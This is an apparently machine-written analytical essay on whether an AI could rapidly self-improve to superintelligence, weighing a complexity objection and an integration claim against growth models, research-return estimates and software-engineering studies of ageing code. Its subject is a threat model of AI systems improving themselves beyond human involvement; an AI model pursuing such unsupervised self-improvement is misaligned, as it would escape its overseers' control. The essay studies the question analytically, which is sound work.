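# Whether unintended complexity would block a rapid jump to superintelligence, and whether sapience needs unregulated integration

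## Hard takeoff and the two claims against it

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within days to months. Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. In a soft takeoff, the same change takes years or decades. Recursive self-improvement would drive a hard takeoff, with each improved version of the AI better at making the next.

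Advocates of the idea usually mean an enormous gap by "greatly". The philosopher David Thorstad cites examples in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel require intelligence at least two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, and David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Loosemore and Goertzel's figure is hard to interpret because intelligence has no agreed unit.

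Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines will soon reach the human level, though he notes that other sceptics tend to doubt one or the other. He instead attacks the assumed growth rates, which he thinks are far too steep, and sustained for far too long, to accept on the evidence so far. Two further claims concern the internal workings of intelligent systems. The complexity objection is that each round of self-improvement adds unintended complexity, until further improvement stalls. The integration claim is that sapience emerges only when many systems join without a controlling design, so no project can produce it on schedule.

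### How fast a takeoff has to be

Writers use the same terms for takeoffs of different lengths. In *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the research group AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. These classes leave out takeoffs that last weeks. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure the time between the first near-human AI and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They call a takeoff fast if this takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. The definitions of hard and soft takeoff above use the same boundary.

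So a jump that takes three months counts as hard, as fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and as only moderate for Bostrom. These differences matter when arguing against the idea because Bostrom, as Thorstad reads him, thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely. An argument that rules out only a takeoff in an afternoon leaves most of that range possible.

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) instead defines takeoff speed by economic growth. It argues that a slow takeoff is more likely, because somebody will build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI before anybody builds the real thing, and the worse version would already transform the world. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four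 years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest world economic growth in history.

Christiano's condition is also compatible with a hard takeoff. Suppose that AI somewhat below the human level doubles world output in four years, and that a later system then goes from human level to superintelligence in ten weeks. This scenario meets both his condition and the definition of a hard takeoff. His condition is about how much the weaker systems achieve beforehand, so showing that this earlier progress will be gradual does not rule out a rapid jump from human level to superintelligence.

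CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes a takeoff's speed, which is how long it lasts, from its continuity, which is whether capabilities rise smoothly and predictably or in sudden jumps. On this account, a fast takeoff could still be continuous. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a hard takeoff, debated the question in September 2021. The summary in *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* combines speed and continuity, using "soft" for a continuous ramp without huge jumps and "hard" for a phase change.

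A hard takeoff is also only a jump in capability, though many accounts include what a superintelligent system could then do to the world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks the fast-takeoff story into a chain of six conditions, including that the system quickly gains the knowledge it lacks and quickly turns that knowledge into control. He mainly disputes the speed of gaining knowledge, since physical experiments take time no matter how clever the experimenter is. But his chain begins with an existing superintelligent agent, while the complexity objection and the integration claim are about whether and when such an agent would exist.

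### Good's argument and the seed AI

The classic argument for expecting such an agent is very short and comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
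3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps follow almost from the definition, but the fourth needs more support. J. S. Hall illustrated the problem with a related case. If people could, given enough time, build an AI equal to themselves, that AI could then build another equal, but unlimited improvement wouldn't follow. Good's machine starts out ahead of its makers, but a similar worry applies, since each generation might beat the last by a smaller margin. Good's argument also includes no timescale. An explosion in his sense could take a week or a century, depending on how much each round yields, which is a question for growth equations.

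Good was sure there would be an intelligence explosion, but he did not assume that anybody would fully understand the first ultraintelligent machine. He expected it to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry whose behaviour his theory of the brain would only partly explain, and he declined to guess what principles later machines would work on.

His argument starts from an ultraintelligent machine that already exists. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, asked how a much weaker system might become one. He called the starting point a seed AI, an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Its parts are primitive at first but already form a complete, if feeble, mind. The system then uses whatever intelligence it has to elaborate its parts and occasionally refactor them, which means reorganising their code without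 changing what it does.

Yudkowsky did not expect this to be quick at first. He thought a young seed AI could improve only small pieces of itself, and only where the programmers had given it a clear measure of success. In the earliest of the stages he laid out, the AI does no more than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing their design. Later it improves a handful of its own components, then takes over a significant share of the work while the programmers still supply nearly all the creativity, and then makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. After that it matches the programmers, overtakes them, and eventually continues to improve without them. *Seed AI*, an entry on the LessWrong forum's wiki, gives a stricter definition, under which the system rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". Most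 of Yudkowsky's stages would not count as self-improvement by that standard.

Yudkowsky distinguished the late stages by whether improvements feed back into the improver. In a weakly self-improving process, a constant improver works on a growing stock of material. Evolution worked this way on genes, and human brains work this way on culture, where accumulated knowledge makes more knowledge easier to get while the brain stays much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements also make the improver more intelligent. Whether that leads anywhere depends on what he called the ladder question, which is whether climbing one rung reveals enough new opportunities to reach the next. He admitted he had no idea at what point improvement would become open-ended or how fast it would go after that. He was much surer that AI would not linger at the human level, because every route upward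 would have to be blocked at exactly the level *Homo sapiens* happens to occupy, and he found this too much of a coincidence.

### The complexity objection

Neither claim has a founding text, and no known author defends them together. Both are reconstructed from several literatures, and the premises below are an attempt to state them as precisely as possible.

The complexity objection draws mostly on software engineering, especially the idea of technical debt, which is the extra work needed later to change software that somebody wrote quickly or untidily. It also draws on the study of accidents in tightly connected systems, and on what Paul Allen and Mark Greaves call the "complexity brake", the slowing of research on natural systems, above all cognition, as it requires ever more specialised knowledge. The theory of computational complexity is related but more mathematical. It concerns how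 fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, regardless of who solves it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) examines limits on computation that would restrict self-improving programs. Those limits would apply even to a perfectly tidy system, so they support the objection's conclusion but not its reasoning.

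Unintended complexity means interactions and dependencies in a built system that nobody specified and that make the system harder to change later.

1. A hard takeoff requires many rounds of self-improvement in quick succession.
2. Each round alters a working system and adds unintended complexity to it.
3. The more unintended complexity a system has, the more work the next improvement takes.
4. This extra work grows faster than the system's ability to do it, even though each round makes the system more capable.
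5. The resulting slowdown sets in well before superintelligence.
6. So AI does not get from human level to superintelligence within days to months.

Premise 4 is needed because Good and Yudkowsky have an obvious answer to the first three, which is that the intelligence available for dealing with the mess grows along with it. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, reproduces his formula, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort going into the problem) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of making the system smarter by effort). In those terms, the objection is that recalcitrance grows faster than optimisation power because of the system's own history of changes. Premise 5 is about when the slowdown happens, because one that came only after superintelligence would be no objection to a hard takeoff.

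The conclusion allows for superintelligence after decades of slower work, as people who doubt a fast takeoff often do. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, for example, argues against a fast takeoff but broadly agrees with Bostrom that people will quite probably develop superhuman AI, even if it takes a century.

### The integration claim

The other claim is about sapience, which means general understanding and judgement. Sapience is distinct from sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pain, and from general intelligence, which is competence across many kinds of problem. Yudkowsky describes human general intelligence as the ability to model, predict and manipulate fully general regularities of the world. Neither claim depends on whether a machine feels anything.

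The relevant literature includes evolutionary and cognitive accounts of the mind as a collection of interdependent parts, work on emergence (when a whole has properties that its parts lack individually), and recent writing on "patchwork AGI" (general intelligence that a group of AI agents shows but no single agent has). Integration means connecting separate systems so that each can use the others' outputs. It is regulated if rules determine which connections the systems may form, and unregulated otherwise.

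1. Sapience is emergent: a whole can have it although none of its parts does.
2. It emerges only from the integration of many different systems.
3. It emerges only if that integration is unregulated.
4. To produce sapience on schedule, a project would have to settle in advance which connections the systems form, and that is regulation.
5. So no project can produce sapience on schedule.
6. The AI that starts a hard takeoff must be sapient.
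7. So no project can start a hard takeoff on schedule.

Yudkowsky accepts premise 2 but rejects premise 3. He calls intelligence a "supersystem" of many mutually dependent subsystems and blames the field's early failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence. Yet he expects people to design the supersystem, and he considers complexity for its own sake "worse than useless". He thinks the system needs the right parts in the right arrangement, which a designer can aim for.

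The argument depends on premise 6, which is easy to overlook. If a system without sapience could do AI research well enough to keep the loop going, the first five lines could all be true and a project might still start a hard takeoff on schedule. The last line is also only about scheduling, so the list doesn't rule out an unplanned takeoff that is over in a week.

### The tension between them

The two claims are in tension, because disorder stops progress according to the complexity objection, but intelligence requires it according to the integration claim. Anyone who holds both has to explain how the same unplanned connections can give rise to a mind and also keep it from improving.

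The complexity objection and the integration claim can both be true only if the disorder that intelligence needs is also what makes it hard to improve. If intelligence doesn't need the disorder, the integration claim is false. A capable enough system could then clear the disorder away and lose nothing, so the complexity objection would have to rest on how much effort the clearing takes. If intelligence needs the disorder but the disorder doesn't get in the way of further change, the integration claim may be true, but the complexity objection fails, and more disorder might even help. If the disorder is both necessary and an obstacle, the two claims reinforce each other. The natural reply to the complexity objection, that an AI could tidy up its own workings, then fails because tidying would reduce the intelligence the system was trying to increase.

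Yudkowsky, who supports neither claim, gives something close to an example from biology. Evolution produced general intelligence without a plan, by adding one useful thing to another, and it "never refactors its code". DNA has 64 codons, the three-letter units of the genetic code, for 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many codons are redundant. Reassigning one to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins. But in a complex organism, everything above that level relies on the present assignments, so the change would be ruinous unless millions of other changes occurred across the genome at the same time.

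Here one undirected process produced both a mind and a foundation that the process can no longer change. This does not show that the mind depends on the foundation being such a muddle, which the combined view requires. Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson, that the lock-in comes from how evolution works and a seed AI that understood its own design would not inherit it. Evolution gets stuck because it cannot make many dependent changes at once, whereas for people, he writes, "planning coordinated changes is routine".

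## When self-improvement accelerates and when it slows

A machine could go on improving itself forever and still gain very little. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives the example of a system whose every improvement is half the size of the one before. Such a system never gets beyond twice its original intelligence. If it starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, the total creeps towards 200 and never reaches it. (The limit of double holds only if the first gain is at most half the starting level. A first gain of 100 would lead towards 300.)

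Walsh chose one half for illustration, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If each gain is nine-tenths of the last, the same system approaches a limit of 600. If the gains stay equal, progress is linear and has no ceiling, and if each gain exceeds the last by a fixed proportion, growth is exponential. We can't tell from Good's argument which of these to expect.

Walsh, a computer scientist, was sure that superhuman AI would come, and in 2016 he thought it was 30 or 40 years away, but he doubted that there would be runaway self-improvement. He also noted that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line when measured on a logarithmic scale. Economists who model the feedback loop of self-improvement mostly avoid choosing a scale for intelligence by measuring the efficiency of AI software instead.

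### The growth model

Many recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives growth:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of AI software. If a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally capable model with half the compute (computing power), A has doubled.
- R is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
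- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.7 they make it only about 1.6 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given effort can achieve by about 29%.

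While people do the research, a company has to hire more of them to raise R. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run at once, so R doubles whenever A does. With suitable units R = A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is less than β, the growth rate falls, but A still rises without limit, unlike the intelligence of Walsh's system.

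In the accelerating case, if each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into five times the length of the first. This is Walsh's sum applied to time instead of intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen, since some limit would intervene first. He also shows that slightly different equations produce growth that is faster than any exponential but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date.

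Ord's more practical point is about generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. Growth can't run off to infinity unless this time shrinks towards zero. Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, a six-month takeoff has room for at most two generations, so each would have to be an enormous step. Developers may get around this by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, though nobody knows how far that can go.

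A is also a poor proxy for intelligence. The equation describes a growing workforce of AI researchers who may be no cleverer than before, and Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He thinks it might serve as a lower bound, because an AI could also choose to work on becoming smarter. But a bigger workforce helps little if its members can't do the work well. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, observe that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

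### Estimates of the returns to software research

λ exceeds β when λ/β exceeds 1, and the ratio is easier to estimate than either number alone. When software improves at a steady pace, λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple in a year, the ratio is 1.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated the ratio in two ways. They first used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three. But the uncertainty is very large. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1.

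Their other measure combined OpenAI's staff numbers with its spending on compute. The growth rates they used imply a ratio of about 0.96, just under the threshold. Neither measure is good. The count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique in today's language models that draws heavily on computer vision research, and the OpenAI figures leave out academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort, so including it would raise the ratio.

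Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate if the paper-based estimates held after full automation. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of A would take about 76% as long as the previous one. They assumed 4.5 months for the first doubling, roughly the recent pace. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, but in Jones's theory, as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate work. The ratio may still be right if both numbers are too high, since a record of steady growth lets us estimate only the ratio. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between the two numbers. If we lower λ to 1 and keep the same ratio, the calculation gives about 23 months instead of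 17.

Compute is a more serious problem for the accelerating case. Researchers need computers to run experiments, and a larger AI workforce would have to share the existing ones. Ho and Whitfill tried a standard correction in which extra workers still help but experimental compute stays fixed. It divides the ratio by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. The central range falls from 1.2 to 1.9 down to roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

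Josephson reports evidence in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and test. Past estimates of λ/β may therefore be too high, because they come from years when compute was growing very fast, and some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from better hardware.

How much this matters for a takeoff depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through one formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Even that limit would allow two and a half years of progress in a month. The correction may also be too large if AI gets better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest that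 the usual estimates could miss the value of greater intelligence, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

All these figures describe a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate without more staff or compute. They put the return to research at about 1 and measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On their rough calculation, the loop accelerates only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

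The observed figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it were accurate, the gain would be only about 9% per point. That is an average, and they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the newest models could be closer to the threshold than the average is.

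They also doubt that the loop will stay equally strong. AI will probably improve some parts of the software much more than others, which could cause a growth spurt that ends when those parts have little room left to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

### Adding unintended complexity

None of these models has a separate term for unintended complexity. Past estimates of β may include some of its effect, because human researchers also had to work with messy systems. The complexity objection holds only if rapid self-improvement creates enough extra complexity to slow the loop.

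A simple extension shows how much would be enough. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no published estimate lies behind it. Suppose that complexity grows as A^γ (gamma). At γ = 0.1, doubling A adds about 7% to the complexity, and at γ = 0.3 it adds about 23%. Suppose also that each 1% rise in complexity cuts research output by δ% (delta), a quantity that researchers can at least try to measure in ordinary software. If AI does all the research, then:

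growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β − γδ)

Complexity therefore lowers the exponent by γδ. The table uses λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.7, and assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings.

| γ | Exponent | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold rise in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no added complexity) | 0.20 | 13% shorter | 26 months |
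| 0.1 | 0.13 | 9% shorter | 31 months |
| 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.7% longer | 46 months |
| 1 | −0.50 | 41% longer | 28 years |

Complexity can remove the acceleration without stopping progress. At γ = 0.1, growth still accelerates, but more gently. At γ = 0.3, it no longer accelerates, but progress is hardly slower, because ten doublings at a steady 4.5 months each would take 45 months.

Steady exponential growth can also be very fast, because the time it takes depends on k as well as on the exponent, and k could be high from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. With λ = 0.7, a thousandfold increase in effort would speed up growth about 126 times. That figure is not a literal forecast, since experiments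 take time to run however many researchers there are. But even a tenfold speed-up would bring the first doubling down to two weeks, and at γ = 0.3 the thousandfold rise in software efficiency would then take less than five months. We can't tell from the model whether software a thousand times as efficient would amount to superintelligence.

The fourth premise of the complexity objection is that the extra work grows faster than the system's ability to do it. In the model, this means that γδ is greater than λ − β. This requires γ to exceed about 0.29 with the values in the table, or 0.56 with Chan and colleagues' averages. If the compute correction is right, growth slows down even with no added complexity, so the objection is true but hardly needed to explain the slowdown.

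The next premise, that the slowdown comes well before superintelligence, is much harder to satisfy, because an exponent slightly below zero makes almost no difference over ten doublings. The objection requires something closer to the last row, where complexity grows as fast as the software itself and takes a lot of effort to work with. Even there, A never stops rising, so a complete stall would require a ceiling like Walsh's.

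Walsh also cites Allen and Greaves's complexity brake as a reason the problems might get harder faster than AI improves. This belongs in β rather than γδ because it concerns how difficult minds are to understand, and it would slow the tidiest possible designer just as much.

### Whether diminishing returns settle the question

Thorstad also uses diminishing returns to argue against the growth rates that advocates of an intelligence explosion assume. He argues that exponential growth is often too slow to produce an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a fixed date. In Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

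Thorstad wants evidence that such growth would last, because fast growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. The United Nations projection Thorstad cites shows it levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

He also expects good ideas for improving AI to become harder to find, as they have in other fields. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the computer chip industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, but its research became eighteen times less productive, and it made up the difference with vast amounts of extra labour and money.

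The best reply is that the chip example supports both sides. Ideas got much harder to find, but chips still improved exponentially because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. The supply of people and money eventually limits human research effort, but in a closed loop, where software does the research, effort grows with the software. Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, which the growth model already assumes, but it can't show that β is greater than λ.

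Thorstad's demand for evidence of sustained growth holds up better. The estimates of λ/β cover a short period and are consistent with values far below 1. Chan and colleagues accept that computational and physical limits must eventually push the ratio below 1, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. However, exponential growth with a short enough doubling time would be enough for a hard takeoff, even if growth never approached infinity. The required gain is also smaller if a system can greatly exceed people without being hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent.

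Yudkowsky defends the explosion with a different kind of evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). For him, the main question is the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind gets when it uses its thinking to build better minds. There was no example of such a self-improvement loop to study, so he looked at human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years under natural selection, whose power to improve them stayed constant. If better minds had become steeply harder to reach, the later steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, and he saw no sign of that. Brains also need a lot of energy to grow and run, so larger ones must have kept bringing enough benefit to make up for it.

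He was wary of projecting from the history of technology. Moore's law describes progress by engineers whose minds stayed roughly the same, and engineers who thought faster with each new chip might have produced a very different curve. He wanted both sides to write their assumed returns as equations and say which observations would refute them. The estimates of λ and β partly meet this request.

The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks because natural selection improved brains from outside, and our ancestors did not use their larger brains to design the next ones. At most, the record suggests that the difficulty (β) was not rising steeply over that range. It provides very little evidence about λ, the benefit of putting more thought into the search. A selection effect, which Yudkowsky discusses, also weakens the evidence, because only a species whose evolution got this far could ask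 the question.

Walsh adds that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve that intelligence. People find it much easier to improve at one task than at learning in general, and scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over the past century. In 2016 he also noted that better speech recognition had not led to better deep learning, the technique behind it, and that people had made all the improvements. This last point holds up poorly now that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues also cite cases in which these systems beat human experts at AI research tasks. The feedback loop that Walsh thought was missing now partly exists, though how strong it is remains unclear.

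### What a system can improve on its own

In Bostrom's formula, intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance (the difficulty of making the system smarter) stays constant while the system's own effort rises with its intelligence. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) considers the case where recalcitrance rises with intelligence too. If both rise in proportion, they cancel out, and intelligence goes up by about the same amount each month instead of exploding.

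This is a strong assumption. In the growth model, it corresponds to an exponent of −1, for instance λ = 1 and β = 2, which gives a ratio of 0.5. That is far below Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, though it is inside one of their intervals and close to what remains after the compute correction. So the evidence doesn't rule out Benthall's case, but support for it would come mostly from that correction. He offers the case only as a reason to take recalcitrance seriously, and admits that it is not decisive.

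His main argument is about prediction, which he regards as part of any kind of intelligence. He models an ideal predictor that starts with prior beliefs about which explanations are likely and updates them as data come in. This predictor can improve in four ways.

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
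- It can start from better prior beliefs, but Benthall thinks it has no intelligent way of choosing these without data.
- It can get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

An AI system can't improve very far by rewriting its own code. It soon needs new hardware and data, which may become harder to get as it improves.

This argument matters only if the system starts near the limit. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 since 2019, so software was evidently far from its limits then and may still be. The point about prior beliefs is also less restrictive than it sounds, because a system that tests several learning algorithms and keeps the best one has in effect used data to choose how its successor will learn.

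Data could still be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues expect that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can partly replace internet text by attempting problems and learning from whether the attempts succeed. AI research has the same advantage, because an AI agent can change code, run it and measure the result. In biology, the feedback is slower and more expensive.

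Benthall's limits would therefore affect AI research less than research on most other subjects, so self-improvement could speed up while the system's knowledge of the rest of the world lagged behind. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, concentrated in work that is easy to check, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would fall short of a hard takeoff unless the gains spread to nearly all cognitive work.

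## Unintended complexity and how it slows further change

The growth model shows how much unintended complexity would slow self-improvement, but its numbers are invented. Software engineers have studied similar quantities in real programs since the 1970s. People wrote and maintained those programs, so the findings only partly apply to a self-improving AI.

### How interactions multiply

A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could interact, which is 45 pairs for ten parts and 4,950 for 100. Adding a part to the ten-part system creates ten new pairs to check, while adding one to the 100-part system creates 100, even though the new part may be no more useful there. Any pair that nobody checks may interact in an unintended way.

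Designers can prevent most of these interactions. Suppose they sort the 100 parts into ten groups of ten and allow only one connection between any two groups. Each group then has 45 possible pairs, for a total of 450, and there are 45 connections between groups. That makes 495, a tenth of the original number. Modular design like this works as long as parts in different groups affect each other only through the permitted connections.

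In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986), who had managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, doubted that any single advance could do much to reduce the complexity of software. He divided the difficulties of programming into two kinds. Essential complexity belongs to the problem itself, meaning the data, relationships and algorithms that a program has to get right in any programming language. Accidental complexity comes from the tools used to write the program, such as an awkward language or a slow machine. He counted interactions between parts as essential. A larger program has more *different* parts, because programmers merge any two that are alike, and its complexity usually grows much faster than its size.

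"Accidental" complexity in this sense is different from unintended complexity. A clumsy programming language adds accidental complexity, but everybody who uses the language knows about the trouble it causes. Unintended complexity can also arise when two features that a program needs clash in a way nobody foresaw. Some unintended complexity therefore comes from the essential parts of a system, and tidying the code won't remove it.

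Brooks used the distinction to argue that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Better tools remove only accidental work, so they can give a tenfold gain only if that work takes up more than nine-tenths of all effort. If it takes up half, perfect tools can at most double productivity. He didn't expect AI to bring such a gain either, which in 1986 meant things like speech recognition and rule-based expert systems, because the hard part of programming is "deciding what to say, not saying it". But an AI that could drive a hard takeoff would have to decide what to build as well as write the code, so his limit wouldn't apply to it.

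### How a program ages

Belady and Lehman (1976) later analysed 21 releases of OS/360 in *A model of large program development*, one of the first quantitative studies of ageing software. They proposed the first of what became known as Lehman's laws of software evolution. Under these laws, a system in use keeps changing until it is cheaper to freeze it and build a new one, and its structure decays as it changes "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce" the disorder.

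They measured complexity by the share of the system's modules (separate units of code) that developers had to touch for each release. On their fitted trend, this share rose from 26% at the tenth release to 62% at the twentieth, while the system grew by about 200 modules per release. Together, these trends imply that developers touched about 720 modules to achieve that growth at the tenth release and about 2,950 at the twentieth.

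Over the system's life, developers worked through about 11 modules a day, and major changes in methods, tools and staffing made no significant difference to that rate. Releases therefore took longer and longer. The system grew roughly with the logarithm of its age, so its growth slowed severely but had no upper limit.

Belady and Lehman admitted that their measure was inadequate. A release with ambitious new features would change many modules even in a well-structured system, so the measure depends on both the state of the software and the kind of work people were doing on it. They did find similar trends in two other systems, one from a programming organisation outside IBM.

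They also found signs that haste made things worse. Three releases grew by more than about 400 modules. The first was so poor that it needed an unplanned clean-up release, and the other two brought serious delays and disappointing performance. After one of these, the operating system unexpectedly split into at least two separate systems. When developers touched more modules per day, they also had to touch a larger share of the system, perhaps because hurried teams fixed the symptoms of faults instead of the causes. This correlation isn't conclusive, because both figures come partly from the same data, but it bears directly on a hard takeoff, which would require many rounds of change in quick succession.

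In a simple model of fault repair, complexity could increase even if the number of faults doesn't. Every round of repairs removes some faults and introduces others, so the faults come to have different histories. One may date from the original design, another from a repair, and a third from the repair of that repair. The number of possible histories doubles with each round, and Belady and Lehman treated it as a measure of complexity. This measure exaggerates the problem, because a system with 100 faults can't contain more than 100 different histories at once.

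### Entanglement in machine learning

Components of a machine-learning system can also affect each other through data, which makes the connections harder to see. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, sums up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model that predicts from many inputs gives each one a weight, and the best weight for each depends on all the others. If engineers add, remove or alter one input, the rest may need new weights. Changes to the training data or settings can have the same effect.

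One consequence is called an improvement deadlock. Suppose a model predicts delivery times that are always ten minutes too long. Another team needs accurate times quickly, so it trains a second model that takes the first one's output and subtracts ten minutes. When somebody later fixes the first model, the final predictions are ten minutes too short. If teams stack several such corrections, improving any single component can make the whole system worse. Teams may also use a model's output without telling its maintainers, who then can't know what a change will break.

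This is very close to the mechanism the complexity objection requires, because local improvements cause unplanned damage elsewhere. But Sculley and colleagues argue from cases and don't measure how fast the damage accumulates. They also offer remedies. For instance, engineers can escape the deadlock by training the first model to learn the corrections itself.

Hidden connections are especially dangerous in a system that works fast. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor immediately understand, from tight coupling, where one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to intervene. He argued that a system with both will sooner or later have serious accidents, whatever precautions people take. Sculley and colleagues cite a case that fits this description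 well, in which the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

A self-improving AI in a hard takeoff might have both properties. However, Perrow was explaining accidents, not slow progress. An accident would slow self-improvement only if it damaged the system or led someone to stop the work, and a developer who had kept a copy of the last working version could restore it.

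### Whether every improvement adds complexity

The second premise of the complexity objection is that each round of self-improvement adds unintended complexity. In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011) tested Lehman's laws on nine open-source programs, covering 705 releases and a combined 108 years of development. They counted the independent paths through each program's code and the couplings between modules that share data. Both totals rose in all nine programs.

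That is to be expected, since all nine programs also grew. Coupling fell in eight of the nine relative to the number of possible pairs of modules. Bash, a program for typing commands to a computer, grew from 65 modules to 136, which raised the number of possible pairs from 2,080 to 9,180, but its coupling increased by a smaller factor. Real programs therefore don't follow the worst case, in which every part interacts with every other.

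Comparing coupling with all possible pairs of modules can hide growing entanglement, though, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of modules. If coupling grew as the number of modules to the power of 1.5, its share of the possible pairs would fall even as the average module became more entangled. So the result counts against the most extreme version of the premise but leaves milder versions open.

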